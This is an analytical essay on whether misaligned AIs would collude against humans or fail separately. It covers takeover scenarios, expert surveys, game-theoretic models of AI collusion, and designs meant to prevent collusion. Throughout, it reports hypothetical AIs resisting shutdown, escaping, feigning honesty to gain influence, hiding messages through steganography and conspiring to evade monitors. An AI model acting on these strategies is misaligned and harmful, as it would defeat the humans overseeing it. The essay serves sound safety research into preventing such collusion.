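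The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes such an alliance more fully. It changes the story so that three American companies are almost level and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and the Chinese company's misaligned model, Deep-1, receives the copy to study. Each AI would do best by cooperating while that helped and then seizing power alone. To prevent this, they mix hundreds of thousands of their copies throughout the Chinese company's operations, so that each depends on the other. Neither has a reason to defect because neither is ever strong enough to win alone.

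Agent-4 escapes to other countries, gains control of weapons and helps terrorists make viruses, but it and its ally, the Chinese model, still put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%. America's aligned AI, Elara-3, will soon overtake them, so they offer it a deal instead of revolting. Elara-3 keeps the Earth and a quarter of space, the Chinese model takes half of space, and Agent-4 takes the remaining quarter. The White House accepts, and the AIs design another Consensus-1 to enforce the terms. Humanity survives and prospers but permanently loses three-quarters of what it could have had.

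This outcome raises a difficulty for the coordinated case, because an alliance powerful enough to threaten humanity may also be powerful enough to negotiate good terms, and misaligned AIs that doubt they would win have a reason to settle. The settlement in the story might still count as an existential catastrophe if most of humanity's potential lies in space.

Kokotajlo's published comments suggest that the question had received little attention. He wrote that he "hadn't really considered carefully" what two different misaligned AIs would do if they considered cooperating in the new scenario, where China steals one and has the other study it. He found the pace of events a little too fast and the treaty a little too optimistic, but he took both seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises.

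The second scenario's author acknowledges taking Consensus-1 from the first, so the two are not independent predictions that misaligned AIs will build a joint successor. He tried one ending without it and another in which it upheld the interests of many nations. Both ran into problems, but he could not tell whether this reflected a real feature of the world or a lack of imagination. He also thought the deal could plausibly collapse into a takeover attempt and a world war, and he chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model.

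### Which case the texts argue for

The table below classifies the main texts by the case they come closest to. It includes some from earlier sections.

| Text | Case | How the text supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Single system, with a chapter on competition among many | Argues for both dangers |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Single system | Argues for it |
| Ngo | Misaligned AIs, coordinated or not | Argues for misalignment; the conclusion does not specify cooperation |
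| Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne | Powerful AIs that destroy humanity | Examines how the two premises might fail; the premises do not specify cooperation |
| Carlsmith's report | Any number of misaligned AIs | Argues that the number matters less than whether humans are left out |
| Christiano, *What failure looks like* | Mainly uncoordinated | Argues for it; cooperation could speed it up |
| Critch's two economic scenarios | Uncoordinated, or rival-principals if each system does what its owner wants | Argues through a story about competition |
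| *AI 2027*, race ending | Coordinated | States the first agreement; explains how the AIs could enforce the second |
| AI Futures Project | Coordinated, then a settlement with humans | Explains why neither AI betrays the other |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Uncoordinated or rival-principals | Argues from existing incentives |
| *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* | Rival-principals | Argues for it |

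The uncoordinated case has the most argument behind it, partly because any argument that powerful AIs will be misaligned is also much of the argument for this case. Writers usually assume the coordinated case or assert it in passing. When they defend it, they focus on whether the AIs could win or enforce a bargain, and much less on whether the AIs would prefer each other to humans. The rival-principals case, in which aligned AIs compete, has its own advocates, but texts about AI takeover usually mention rivalry between states only to explain why people deploy unsafe systems.

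This classification shows where the published reasoning is thin, but it is a poor guide to what will happen. A writer may leave out cooperation because they believe, as Carlsmith argues, that the AIs could win without it. A vivid story can also make one case seem more developed than it is, because a story has to show its characters reaching some agreement, while a general argument does not.

### What researchers said in 2020

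Surveys can show which of these dangers researchers consider likely, including researchers who have never published an argument. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) most closely matches the three cases. In August 2020 they sent questions to 135 prominent researchers at organizations working on AI safety and governance, along with some independent researchers, and 75 replied (56%). Respondents were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability that it had happened in each of five ways or in some other way.

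| Scenario | Description in the survey | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world | None |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Several AIs that training has accidentally made influence-seeking fail catastrophically | Coordinated or uncoordinated |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | AIs pursue easily measured goals, and humans permanently lose some influence | Uncoordinated |
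| War | AI worsens a war between humans, whose deliberate actions cause the catastrophe | Rival-principals, if the AIs are aligned |
| Misuse | Someone causes the catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI | None in particular |

None of the five scenarios came out clearly ahead, with median probabilities between 10% and 12.5%. The median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The means were higher, at 15–18% for each of the five and 25% for the rest. Respondents therefore rated war about as likely as the rise of a single superintelligence, which had received far more scrutiny. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AIs take control. Since entering the field, 69% of the researchers had lowered their estimate for the first scenario.

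The respondents disagreed strongly, even though the averages were similar. Nearly two-thirds of them gave at least three of the scenarios 10% or less, yet for every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more. For the superintelligence scenario, a quarter of the answers were 5% or less and a quarter were 20% or more. The respondents also had little confidence in their own estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die).

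*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the survey's unpublished full results, reports that people in government and policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while those in technical work worried more about failures to solve hard optimization problems. The gap was roughly the difference between 10% and 15%. This may be because people know most about the dangers in their own field, or because they chose their field out of fear of those dangers.

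The same post reports that respondents' median estimate of the overall chance of an existential catastrophe from AI was about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. Multiplying this by the median for war suggests a risk of roughly 1% from AI-related war. This figure is rough because the product of two medians need not match what any respondent believed, and the people most worried about war may not have had typical views of the overall risk.

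The survey does not separate the coordinated case from the uncoordinated one, because its description of the second part of *What failure looks like* has several AIs seeking influence but does not specify whether they act together. The answer for war does not measure the rival-principals case either, because it could include wars in which the AIs were misaligned and it leaves out catastrophes in which competition between obedient systems slowly pushed humans aside. Respondents might have put those catastrophes under easily measured goals or "other scenarios".

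The definition of an AI catastrophe was also unclear. It covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that happens because nobody has yet built an aligned AI able to prevent it. Carlier and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear, and one respondent recalled being unsure whether to count them. Carlier and colleagues also acknowledged that the scenarios partly overlapped, and advised readers to treat the results with caution.

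The sample is also narrow. Most of these researchers had chosen careers in reducing AI risk, so they were more worried than AI researchers in general. They answered before there were AI agents that write most of a company's software, and before the 2026 incidents in which many agents acted together.

### Later surveys

Surveys of AI researchers have usually focused more on how likely a catastrophe is than on how it would happen. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) noted that data were still lacking on which scenarios experts find most plausible. Its survey found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas, and that those who knew least about these ideas were the least concerned. Respondents unfamiliar with the ideas might have trouble telling the three cases apart without a careful explanation.

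Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in a large survey by the research group AI Impacts and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that the survey emphasized human extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen, and left the AI's capabilities unclear. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers regard existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. A general question can measure how worried researchers are, but when two people both answer 10%, one may be thinking of a revolt by AIs and the other of a war between states.

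In one poll, 44 of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk answered a question about the existential risk from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. That wording excludes the rival-principals case, in which the systems do what their deployers intend.

AI Impacts reports in its methods *FAQ* that answers in its earlier surveys changed with apparently unimportant differences in how it framed a question, so it continues to ask similar questions in several ways. A survey comparing the three cases would need to do the same, because "AIs cooperate against humanity" and "AIs reach an agreement that leaves humans out" could describe the same event and still get different answers.

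## Would misaligned AIs join forces against humans?

A misaligned AI has no built-in reason to help other misaligned AIs. If one wants to cover the planet with laboratories and another with solar panels, each is an obstacle to the other, and either might do better by helping humans in return for a reward. Some researchers hope to exploit this by having AIs check each other's work and rewarding those that report misconduct. Others expect the AIs to conspire anyway. Some of their arguments assume only that many AIs will be near-copies of one another, while others assume that AIs will be superintelligent and able to make deals without communicating.

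### Copies and near-copies

The AIs might be very similar. Once a company has paid to train an advanced model, most other organizations will find it cheaper to rent copies of it than to train a rival. A government that refuses to depend on a foreign company's AI will train its own, but because a failed attempt is expensive, it will probably copy what worked for the leading developer. Developers also use each generation of AI to help build the next, so one generation's flaws may pass to the next.

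If this is right, the forty systems in the opening story would probably be all aligned or all misaligned, and misaligned ones would have little to bargain over. They would also be harder to catch in time. A misaligned AI that expects a replacement with different goals has a reason to rebel early, while it is still weak, and its failure would warn people. If it expects the replacement to share its goals, it can wait.

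Similar training methods don't necessarily produce similar goals, however. Companies adapt a general model to a particular job by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on examples of that job. A model fine-tuned to trade bonds and one fine-tuned to design vaccines might end up with different goals. People who expect uniformity reply that once a model is capable enough to do either job, fine-tuning mostly determines which job it does and leaves its deeper goals unchanged. That might be true of light fine-tuning, but it is much less certain if companies spend a large part of their training budget on fine-tuning.

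Even exact copies of an AI can be rivals. Two copies share a goal if both want the world to contain as many solar panels as possible, but their goals conflict if each wants to own as many as possible itself. Philosophers call a preference like the one for ownership *indexical*, because what it refers to depends on who has it. The argument from copying is therefore strongest for AIs that care about the state of the world rather than their own position in it.

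### Negotiating faster than humans can

AIs with different goals might still find it easier to deal with each other than with humans. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues this about AGIs (artificial general intelligences, or AIs that can do any mental work a person can) by comparing humanity to a pre-industrial tribe visited by two industrial nations that hate each other. The tribe knows where the local resources are, and it offers to help one nation cheat the other in return for protection. The offer is reasonable, and the nation considers it. But its envoys see the tribe only occasionally and meet their rivals all the time, and they hint at the tribe's offer to win small concessions from them. The rivals work out what is happening and offer something better. The two nations then divide the territory between them, even though they still hate each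 other.

The essay attributes this to bandwidth. The powerful parties go through many more rounds of negotiation with each other than with the weak one, so the final terms favor them. The gap could be much wider with AIs, which might exchange thousands of drafts in the time a human official takes to read one. They might also use *steganography*, hiding messages in ordinary text or code, for instance through slightly odd word choices.

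Some readers disputed the history, pointing out that colonial powers often fought each other and that some native nations did much better than others by choosing the right ally. Even if the comparison holds, it mainly explains why humans would get bad terms. It does less to explain why the AIs would keep their promises to each other, since making a promise quickly doesn't make it more credible.

Humans also control many of the channels that AIs could use to coordinate. One reader of the essay described software that handles a single request and then loses all memory of it. An AI used this way might assess a patient's treatment and, milliseconds later, a building's stability. It would have little opportunity to plot, because it wouldn't know who had asked or whether anyone was watching, and it would remember nothing afterward. But an AI that runs a company for several years needs a memory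 and has to talk to other companies' AIs, so its owner can't isolate it as much.

Misaligned AIs would have trouble conspiring even if they had an open channel for communicating, because human investigators could use it too. The first AI to propose a revolt takes the biggest risk, and any AI that receives the proposal has to work out whether it came from another misaligned AI or from a human pretending to be one.

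### Promises that another AI can check

If two AIs could read each other's code, they might not need to trust each other. For example, two misaligned AIs planning a revolt could each either keep quiet or report the other to the humans. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the AI choosing the row.

| | Other keeps quiet | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep quiet** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Report** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

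Each AI does better by reporting, whatever the other does. It gets 5 rather than 3 if the other keeps quiet, and 1 rather than 0 if the other reports. Both therefore report and get 1 each, although both would prefer the outcome where they keep quiet and get 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and humans are relying on it to keep them safe. Game theorists would say the AIs cooperate if both keep quiet, but for humans this is collusion.

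*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changed the game so that each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before acting. One such program keeps quiet if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise reports. When both AIs submit this program, each gets 3. If one AI submits a different program, the other's program reports, so the AI that deviated gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing its program alone, which makes the pair a *program equilibrium*.

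Collusion is now possible but not guaranteed, because two programs that always report are also an equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any combination of strategies that gives each player at least what it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff, which in this game is 1. Many of these equilibria are unequal. For example, one AI could always keep quiet while the other randomly reports half the time, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 4. The AIs would still have to settle on which equilibrium to write into their programs.

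The rule is also fragile, since a single extra space would make two otherwise identical programs report each other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a sturdier approach in which programs simulate each other. In the version in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), a program cooperates immediately with some small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. If that probability is 5%, two such programs simulate each other to an average depth of about 20 levels. Eventually the program at one level cooperates without simulating, and every level above it copies that choice. With three players, though, each simulation has to start about 1.9 others on average, so the total number of simulations tends to grow without limit. The method may therefore need substantial changes before it works for forty AIs.

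Another approach is a program that searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will keep quiet. It keeps quiet if it finds one and reports if it doesn't. Two copies of this program will both keep quiet if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each needs to prove what the other will do, and that depends on what the other can prove about it. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Roughly, if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs keep quiet. If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and keep quiet, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this, so it can also prove that both programs keep quiet.

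Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues checked this result by computer in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). They also worked out what happens when the suspicious program meets a trusting one, which keeps quiet unless it can prove that its opponent will report. The suspicious program reports and the trusting one keeps quiet, so they get 5 and 0 respectively in the game above. AIs that trusted each other in this way would therefore be easy to betray.

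### When inspection is imperfect

Real AIs would probably see only part of how another AI works. Duclaux and colleagues considered players who can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently. They proved that if these players don't choose programs at random, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, so both AIs report. For instance, asking another AI a set of test questions gives little protection if it can behave well on the tests and differently when the revolt begins. In the researchers' experiments, greater transparency led to more cooperation, but they did not prove that this is always so.

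The greater the reward for treachery, the more reliable inspection has to be. If inspection catches a would-be traitor with probability *q*, and the other AI then reports too, the would-be traitor gets 5(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 5 − 4*q*, on average. An AI that keeps quiet gets 3, so inspection removes the temptation if it works at least half the time. If a successful traitor would get 100 instead of 5, inspection has to work about 98% of the time. An AI that betrayed its allies near the end of a takeover might win the whole world, so checks that could hold a conspiracy together early on might not be good enough by then.

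However, AIs may not need to read each other's code to cooperate. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each program receives only a number, which is the difference between the two programs plus random noise between 0 and 1. Each program cooperates if this number is no higher than its own threshold, and the difference between the programs is the gap between their thresholds. Two programs with thresholds of 1 always cooperate. If one lowers its threshold to 0.9, it defects 20% of the time, but the difference rises to 0.1, so the other defects 10% of the time. In the paper's example, where defecting against a cooperator gives a payoff of 4, lowering the threshold reduces that program's average payoff from 3 to 2.9.

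Small changes in the payoffs matter here too. If the payoff for betrayal is 5, as in the table above, the same trick raises the cheat's payoff to 3.08. Full cooperation then breaks down, and with matching thresholds each AI can sustain cooperation at most two-thirds of the time.

AIs would also have to learn to behave in this way. When the researchers started with random policies and trained each to do as well as possible against the other, both generally ended up defecting. They found partial cooperation when they first trained the policies to cooperate with copies of themselves. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that language models have shown both cooperation and deception in games where they can inspect each other's programs.

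The main practical objection is that rival owners do not want to let their AIs inspect each other. A company can examine its own model with every tool it has, but it will try to keep the model secret from competitors. Techniques for verifying an AI's intentions would therefore probably reach its owner before they reached another company's AI, and an owner who could use them might discover the plot. Theft could get around the secrecy, as it does in the AI Futures Project's scenario, but an AI that has read a stolen copy would still need some assurance that the other side is still running the same code.

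### Building a joint successor

Two companies that want to cooperate can either trade or merge. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, observed that trading involves haggling, enforcing contracts and missing some good deals because each side has information the other lacks. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep managers working for the owners. Dai suggested that two AIs might find merging much more attractive than companies do, because they could create a third AI to pursue both their goals. Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* is an example of such an AI.

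For example, suppose one AI values control of the Earth at 80 and control of the rest of the solar system at 20, and the other values them the other way around. Each has an even chance of winning a war between them, which would destroy a quarter of each region. The expected value of war to each AI is therefore 37.5 (half of 75). Splitting each region evenly would be worth 50 to each. A successor designed to maximize the sum of their values would devote the Earth to the first AI's project and the rest of the solar system to the second's, which would be worth 80 to each.

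Merging is much harder if the AIs want the same resources. If both value every region equally, and twice as much territory is always twice as good, a successor that maximizes a weighted sum of their values gives everything to whichever AI has the larger weight, even if the weights are 51 and 49. The successor could enforce a bargain, but the AIs would first have to agree to write fixed shares into its design or to hold a lottery. They would also have to agree on a scale for comparing their values, and each would have a reason to exaggerate.

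A later essay, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, draws two conclusions from the idea that AIs could merge easily. The first concerns an argument by the economist Robin Hanson, who had compared humans among far more capable machines to retirees choosing a country to live in. Humans would have few skills to sell but could live well if the machines respected property rights, which the machines might do because they needed the same laws to keep the peace among themselves. The essay argues that AIs that can merge don't need those laws, so they would lack this reason to respect human property. It also argues that an AI that lets humans shut it down could not easily merge with one that doesn't, so making AIs controllable might put them at a disadvantage.

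As with Consensus-1, the AIs would have to be able to give a successor exactly the goals they chose, which the humans in this scenario have not learned to do. *A Common-Sense Case* argues that this is one reason humans would be left out. Humans could not check whether the successor served them, and the AIs would not want to teach them how, because that would mean sharing the gains with another party.

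The same essay concedes that the AIs could not build the successor while humans were still around to stop them. The prospect of a fair merger later does not prevent the AIs from betraying each other before then, and an AI that expects to come out of the fighting stronger than its allies may no longer want to merge.

### Cooperating without communicating

In the most ambitious argument, the AIs join forces without any contact. Good reasoners tend to arrive at the same answers because they avoid the many different mistakes that bad reasoners make. Superintelligent AIs might therefore think so similarly that each could predict the others by examining its own reasoning. An AI deciding whether to join a revolt would realize that the others were reasoning the same way and would probably make the same decision it did. *A Common-Sense Case* compares this to two criminals who know each other so well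 that, when the police question them separately, they invent the same alibi without having agreed on one.

In the reporting game, let *r* be the probability that the other AI makes the same choice. Keeping quiet is then worth 3*r* on average, and reporting is worth *r* + 5(1 − *r*). Keeping quiet is better if *r* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

This calculation is disputed because it treats an AI's own choice as information about the other AI's choice. In standard game theory, the first AI's choice doesn't affect the other's, so reporting still leads to a better outcome for the AI that reports. *Logical decision theories* allow the calculation because they hold that two AIs running the same reasoning procedure are in effect choosing what that procedure will output. It is unclear whether training would produce AIs that reason this way.

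Even if it did, AIs that all reason well could still face different decisions, just as two perfect chess players make different moves in different positions. One AI may have a generous owner while another may be about to be replaced, and they might also settle on different ideas of a fair division. Each would need to be confident about the others' circumstances as well as their intelligence.

According to the essay, humans could not join such a deal because they cannot model the AIs' reasoning accurately and the AIs cannot predict every human. But people routinely make believable promises to strangers whose reasoning they can't predict, by paying in advance or signing contracts that a court will enforce. An AI looking for reliable partners might find such assurances sufficient.

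### Designing systems in which collusion fails

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that people could use highly capable AIs safely without first making each of them trustworthy. According to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts part of that report, AIs can collude more easily if they are few and similar, if they can communicate freely and watch each other's actions over many rounds, and if their plan would still work after some defections. Designers can counter these conditions by having several different AIs propose plans, others look for flaws in them, and humans choose. They can also give each AI only the information it needs, limit its messages to certain channels, and keep it from remembering earlier problems. Drexler thinks developers would want most of these features anyway, because competing proposals and independent critics give better answers.

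The number of critics can make a large difference. If each of twenty critics independently has a 90% chance of going along with a deception, the chance that all of them do is about 12%. Copies that share a flaw would lose this advantage. Drexler's proposal therefore needs critics that don't share the same flaws, but if the argument from copying is right, that diversity will be missing.

Critics of the proposal reply that if twenty AIs are much smarter than people and would all do better by cooperating, it is arrogant to assume that people can stop them. They expect the AIs to see that the rules were meant to set them against each other and to find some way around them. Defenders answer that the approach is promising, and that ruling it out would take something closer to a proof than a general appeal to the AIs' intelligence.

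Both sides accept that engineers might get weaker AIs to inform on one another. The critics doubt that this would help for long, because someone would soon build stronger AIs. The defenders think the weaker AIs could use the time before then to strengthen the world's defences, for example by designing protective technology and testing it against simulated attacks.

One suggestion is to give two AIs exactly opposite goals, so that anything good for one is equally bad for the other and no deal could benefit both. This would work in theory, but engineers who could set an AI's goals that precisely would be unlikely to have a misaligned AI.

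Drexler makes a good case that careful developers could prevent collusion in systems that answer questions and review plans, but that doesn't mean companies would do so everywhere. The forty AIs in the opening story are few, remember their past dealings and talk to each other every day, because this makes them more useful to their owners.

### Would the AIs all be on the same side?

The phrase "the AIs" makes an alliance against humans sound more natural than it is. Two AIs with unrelated goals have something to gain by working together, since each would prefer an even chance of controlling the world to being shut down. But one of the AIs and humanity would also have something to gain by working together.

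Imagine that humans and two AIs are about equally powerful, so that any two of them could defeat the third. If the AIs agree to take half the world each, the humans can offer one of them 60% and keep 40%. The AI left out can then offer the humans half, and so on. No division is stable, because some pair could always do better by excluding the third party. The alliance that forms will depend on who can make believable offers, and fast communication or readable code might give the AIs an advantage in making them.

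Humans have something to offer as long as they own property, control the power supply or command loyal AIs. Peaceful trade might also be better for an AI than theft. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies ideas from the economics of government, including competition between jurisdictions, and concludes that under surprisingly weak conditions a greedy superintelligence would not take everything. For instance, a ruler who takes a share of what people produce has a reason to let them prosper, though that reason weakens if machines can produce everything.

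One reader of *A Common-Sense Case* argued that partly aligned AIs, which care somewhat about people, would unite around human interests because those are the one thing they have in common. The reader argued that fully misaligned AIs would then form an opposing alliance of convenience, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. The essay's writer conceded that this argument was stronger than the one the essay set out to refute.

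Even slight concern for humans could be enough to make AIs prefer serving humans to dividing the world among themselves. Suppose ten AIs each value resources devoted to human welfare at 0.1 per unit and resources devoted to their own private project at 0.9. If they divide 100 units equally among their projects, each gets 10 units, which it values at 9. If they devote all 100 units to human welfare, each values the result at 10. All ten would therefore prefer the second option, even though each cares nine times as much about its own project.

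This works only if the AIs care about the same thing. If training led them to value high approval ratings rather than welfare, they would cooperate to get high ratings. This also requires some AIs to be better aligned than others, or all of them to be partly aligned. If the AIs are near-copies with no concern for people at all, humans have no natural allies among them.

### The minimum a conspiracy needs

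Humans have overthrown governments without reading each other's minds or merging their goals, and AIs might not need to do either to join forces against humans. They would need some way to recognize one another, which could be as simple as knowing they came from the same training. Each would have to expect more from victory, including whatever fight or settlement followed it, than from the best offer humans could make. The plot would also have to survive the members most tempted to betray it.

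That last requirement is probably the hardest to meet. One informer might be enough to ruin a plot with forty members. In that case, if each member independently has a 99% chance of staying loyal, the plot has about a two-thirds chance of avoiding betrayal. At 90%, the chance is about 1.5%. Near-copies might do much better, because they would tend to stay loyal or defect together. A small group that controlled weapons or power grids would also have fewer potential informers than a revolt by every AI.

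Someone who doubts that AI will ever be superintelligent can dismiss only some of the ways misaligned AIs might form an alliance. Copies can share a goal at any level of ability. Fast negotiation depends mainly on how quickly the AIs run, though writing messages that expert inspectors could never detect might take superhuman skill. Comparing two files is easy, but proving what a large neural network will do is far beyond current methods. Building a faithful joint successor and cooperating through reasoning alone would both require AIs to solve problems that humans couldn't.

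Less capable agents can still make sacrifices to help each other. Duclaux and colleagues note that some of the agents in the 2026 Hugging Face incident ended their own runs to get information for others. The precautions Drexler recommends are therefore worth taking well before AIs can prove theorems about each other. They are also more likely to work at that stage, while people can still understand most of what the AIs send one another.

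## Misaligned AIs that pursue separate goals

Even if humans prevented every conspiracy among misaligned AIs, the AIs could still cause a catastrophe. A shock could make one system after another fail. A single system could launch an attack that nobody can stop. Or many systems could each do a little harm that adds up to more than people can survive. Rivalry among the AIs might protect people, though it would help much more against some of these dangers than others.

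### A cascade of failures

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a society that has handed most of its important work to AI. The second part is about systems that seek influence, although nobody asked them to. Training searches through a huge number of ways of thinking and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will score well, because doing its job is a good way to get more responsibility.

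Christiano was unsure how often training would produce influence-seeking AIs. Influence is useful for many different goals, and few of those goals match what developers intend. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might acquire roughly the right goals before it is clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

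AIs that seek influence would be hard to find and remove. If people give more responsibility to AIs that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. People could use other AIs to look for impostors, but training might make some of those AIs seek influence too.

For a long time the failures are small. An automated company might disappear with its investors' money, or a policing system might start seizing property and resist when officials try to shut it down. People fix each problem and keep using AI, eventually depending on it so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed at once. From then on, an influence-seeking system may expect to gain more from a collapse than from continuing to do its job.

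Christiano thinks the collapse would probably start with a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, and the disruption puts others in situations unlike any in their training, so they fail too. Frightened people make further mistakes. Automated traders reacting to one another have caused something similar on a small scale in financial markets, but the markets recovered. After Christiano's cascade, people are left with powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably can't get rid of. He also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces don't carry it out.

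One reader objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would police each other. Every world leader could launch a coup on the same day, the reader said, but that doesn't make it likely. Another reader replied that something like this did happen in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves without any strong agreement. AIs might also act because they expect humans to take back control eventually, or because they see a chance to seize human property during the chaos. The first reader still thought the outcome depended on how powerful each system was. It would be hard for enough of them to act together against the rest if each had about as much power as a company, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country.

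The warlord example shows that many subordinates can turn on a government without a joint plan, but it doesn't show how often they will. Small differences between them can determine whether a rebellion spreads. Suppose that one of forty AIs would rebel in a blackout whatever the others did, a second would rebel once it saw one rebellion, a third once it saw two, and so on. A blackout would then turn all forty against their owners. But if the second AI waited to see two rebellions, only the first would rebel. Both groups of AIs would behave the same way in normal times, so people couldn't tell from years of good behaviour which group they had.

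*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* compares the situation to a coup. Each AI behaves well while humans seem to be in control, because it expects the others to crush any revolt. If humans seem to be losing control, it expects the others to join in and is no longer deterred. The easier it would be for the AIs to win together, the fewer of them need to revolt before the rest join. Christiano called these conclusions speculative and put the chance of such outcomes in the tens of percent.

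### An attack by one system

In a world with many capable AIs, one that misbehaves is usually stopped early, because other systems can oppose it, report it or help people correct the problem. A lone attacker therefore has to either succeed before the others can react or choose a method they can't or won't stop.

How AIs respond to an attack by another AI may depend on what they stand to lose. If one system tried to seize every power station, all the others would be in danger, so even those that cared nothing for humans would have a reason to help defend the stations. An engineered disease wouldn't harm computers. AIs that still needed people to repair power lines and build chips would want to stop it, but AIs that could do this work with robots might not try.

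If nobody can stop such attacks, every additional system adds to the danger. Suppose each AI has a 1% chance per year of launching an attack that would destroy humanity unless someone stopped it. Without any defence, the chance of catastrophe within ten years is about 10% with one AI and about 98% with forty that act independently. If the other AIs could stop 99% of attacks, the risk from the forty would fall to about 4%. The danger from a lone attacker therefore depends heavily on whether defenders can prepare in time. The *lag-attack-defense model* is a way to examine this by comparing how long attackers and defenders need.

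### Harm that adds up

AIs can also ruin people without attacking anyone. For example, ten AI systems might run factories along a river in a valley where people need 25% of the water to live. If each system takes 8%, only 20% is left for people.

No single system threatens anyone. One system alone would leave 92% of the water, and even nine would leave 28%. An inspector who visited each factory separately would find nothing alarming, and a rule against any factory taking more than 10% of the water would not affect any of them.

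A small cut by every system would end the shortage, because if each took 7.5% of the water instead of 8%, people would have exactly what they need. But a system that made this cut alone would leave them with only 20.5%. Even if one system stopped taking water completely, the other nine could bring back the shortage by taking 8.5% each.

This resembles the *tragedy of the commons*, in which herders who share a pasture each add animals until the grass is gone. The herders suffer from the damage themselves, which gives them a reason to agree on a limit. But the factories might have all the water they need, leaving only the people without enough. The AIs would then have no selfish reason to agree on a limit, so people would have to impose one.

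In a real valley, people could close a factory, bring in water or move away. The same process would threaten humanity only if it used up something that people everywhere need and can't replace, and if people had lost the power to stop it. The first part of *What failure looks like* describes how they might lose that power. AI is much better at pursuing targets that are easy to measure than at serving the purposes behind them. An automated police force might reduce reported crimes by discouraging complaints, and companies might increase profits by manipulating customers and regulators.

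At first, people notice these problems and choose better targets. Eventually society becomes too complicated for people to do this without AI, which is itself pursuing some measurable target. Millions of AI systems then resist large reforms that would lower their scores. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. People may really be getting richer for a while, so they disagree about whether anything is wrong. In the valley, the water authority's AI might report that supplies were adequate, because officials judged it by how few people complained.

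### Does disunity protect humans?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in *The polarity problem* that humans would probably be safer with many superintelligent AIs than with one. If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, a single dominant AI would probably be misaligned, while a large population would include some aligned AIs. Humans might also gain some influence by joining coalitions with AIs that don't share their values, as small states do by allying with larger ones.

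This helps only if the allies are strong enough to protect people. Suppose there are forty equally powerful AIs whose values are independent of each other. If humans need at least seven aligned AIs to survive, their chances are about 10%, the same as with a single AI. If they need at least ten, their chances are only about 0.5%, much worse than with a single AI. Coalitions with misaligned AIs could improve these odds.

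Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein caution that even if many of the AIs are aligned, they might fight a long and pointless war with the rest, and humanity could end up as a "civilian casualty". They concede that, if such wars are likely enough, a single gamble could be safer, because humans only have to survive it once. If a world of many AIs had a 5% chance each year of a war that killed everyone, humanity's chance of survival would fall below 10% after 45 years. At 1% a year, this would take about 230 years. Bargaining theory can help assess whether the AIs would fight at all, since a settlement could spare them the damage.

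If misaligned AIs are not united, some humans could also keep control while others lose it. One reader of *What failure looks like* imagined a world in which AI systems and their robot armies take over the United States and China, while Japan's remain under human control. If the powers are evenly balanced, AI-controlled and human-controlled states could both last. This would be terrible for most people but would leave part of humanity with real power.

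In the river valley, however, disunity is part of the problem. A single system that controlled the whole river and had any use for people could set aside the 25% they need. Ten competing systems might still take too much, even if each had some use for people, because none could make the others stop.

### Revolts that come too early

Rivalry might also help humans by forcing misaligned AIs to revolt too early and fail, which would warn humans. An AI that expects stronger competitors to emerge can't wait indefinitely for the best moment.

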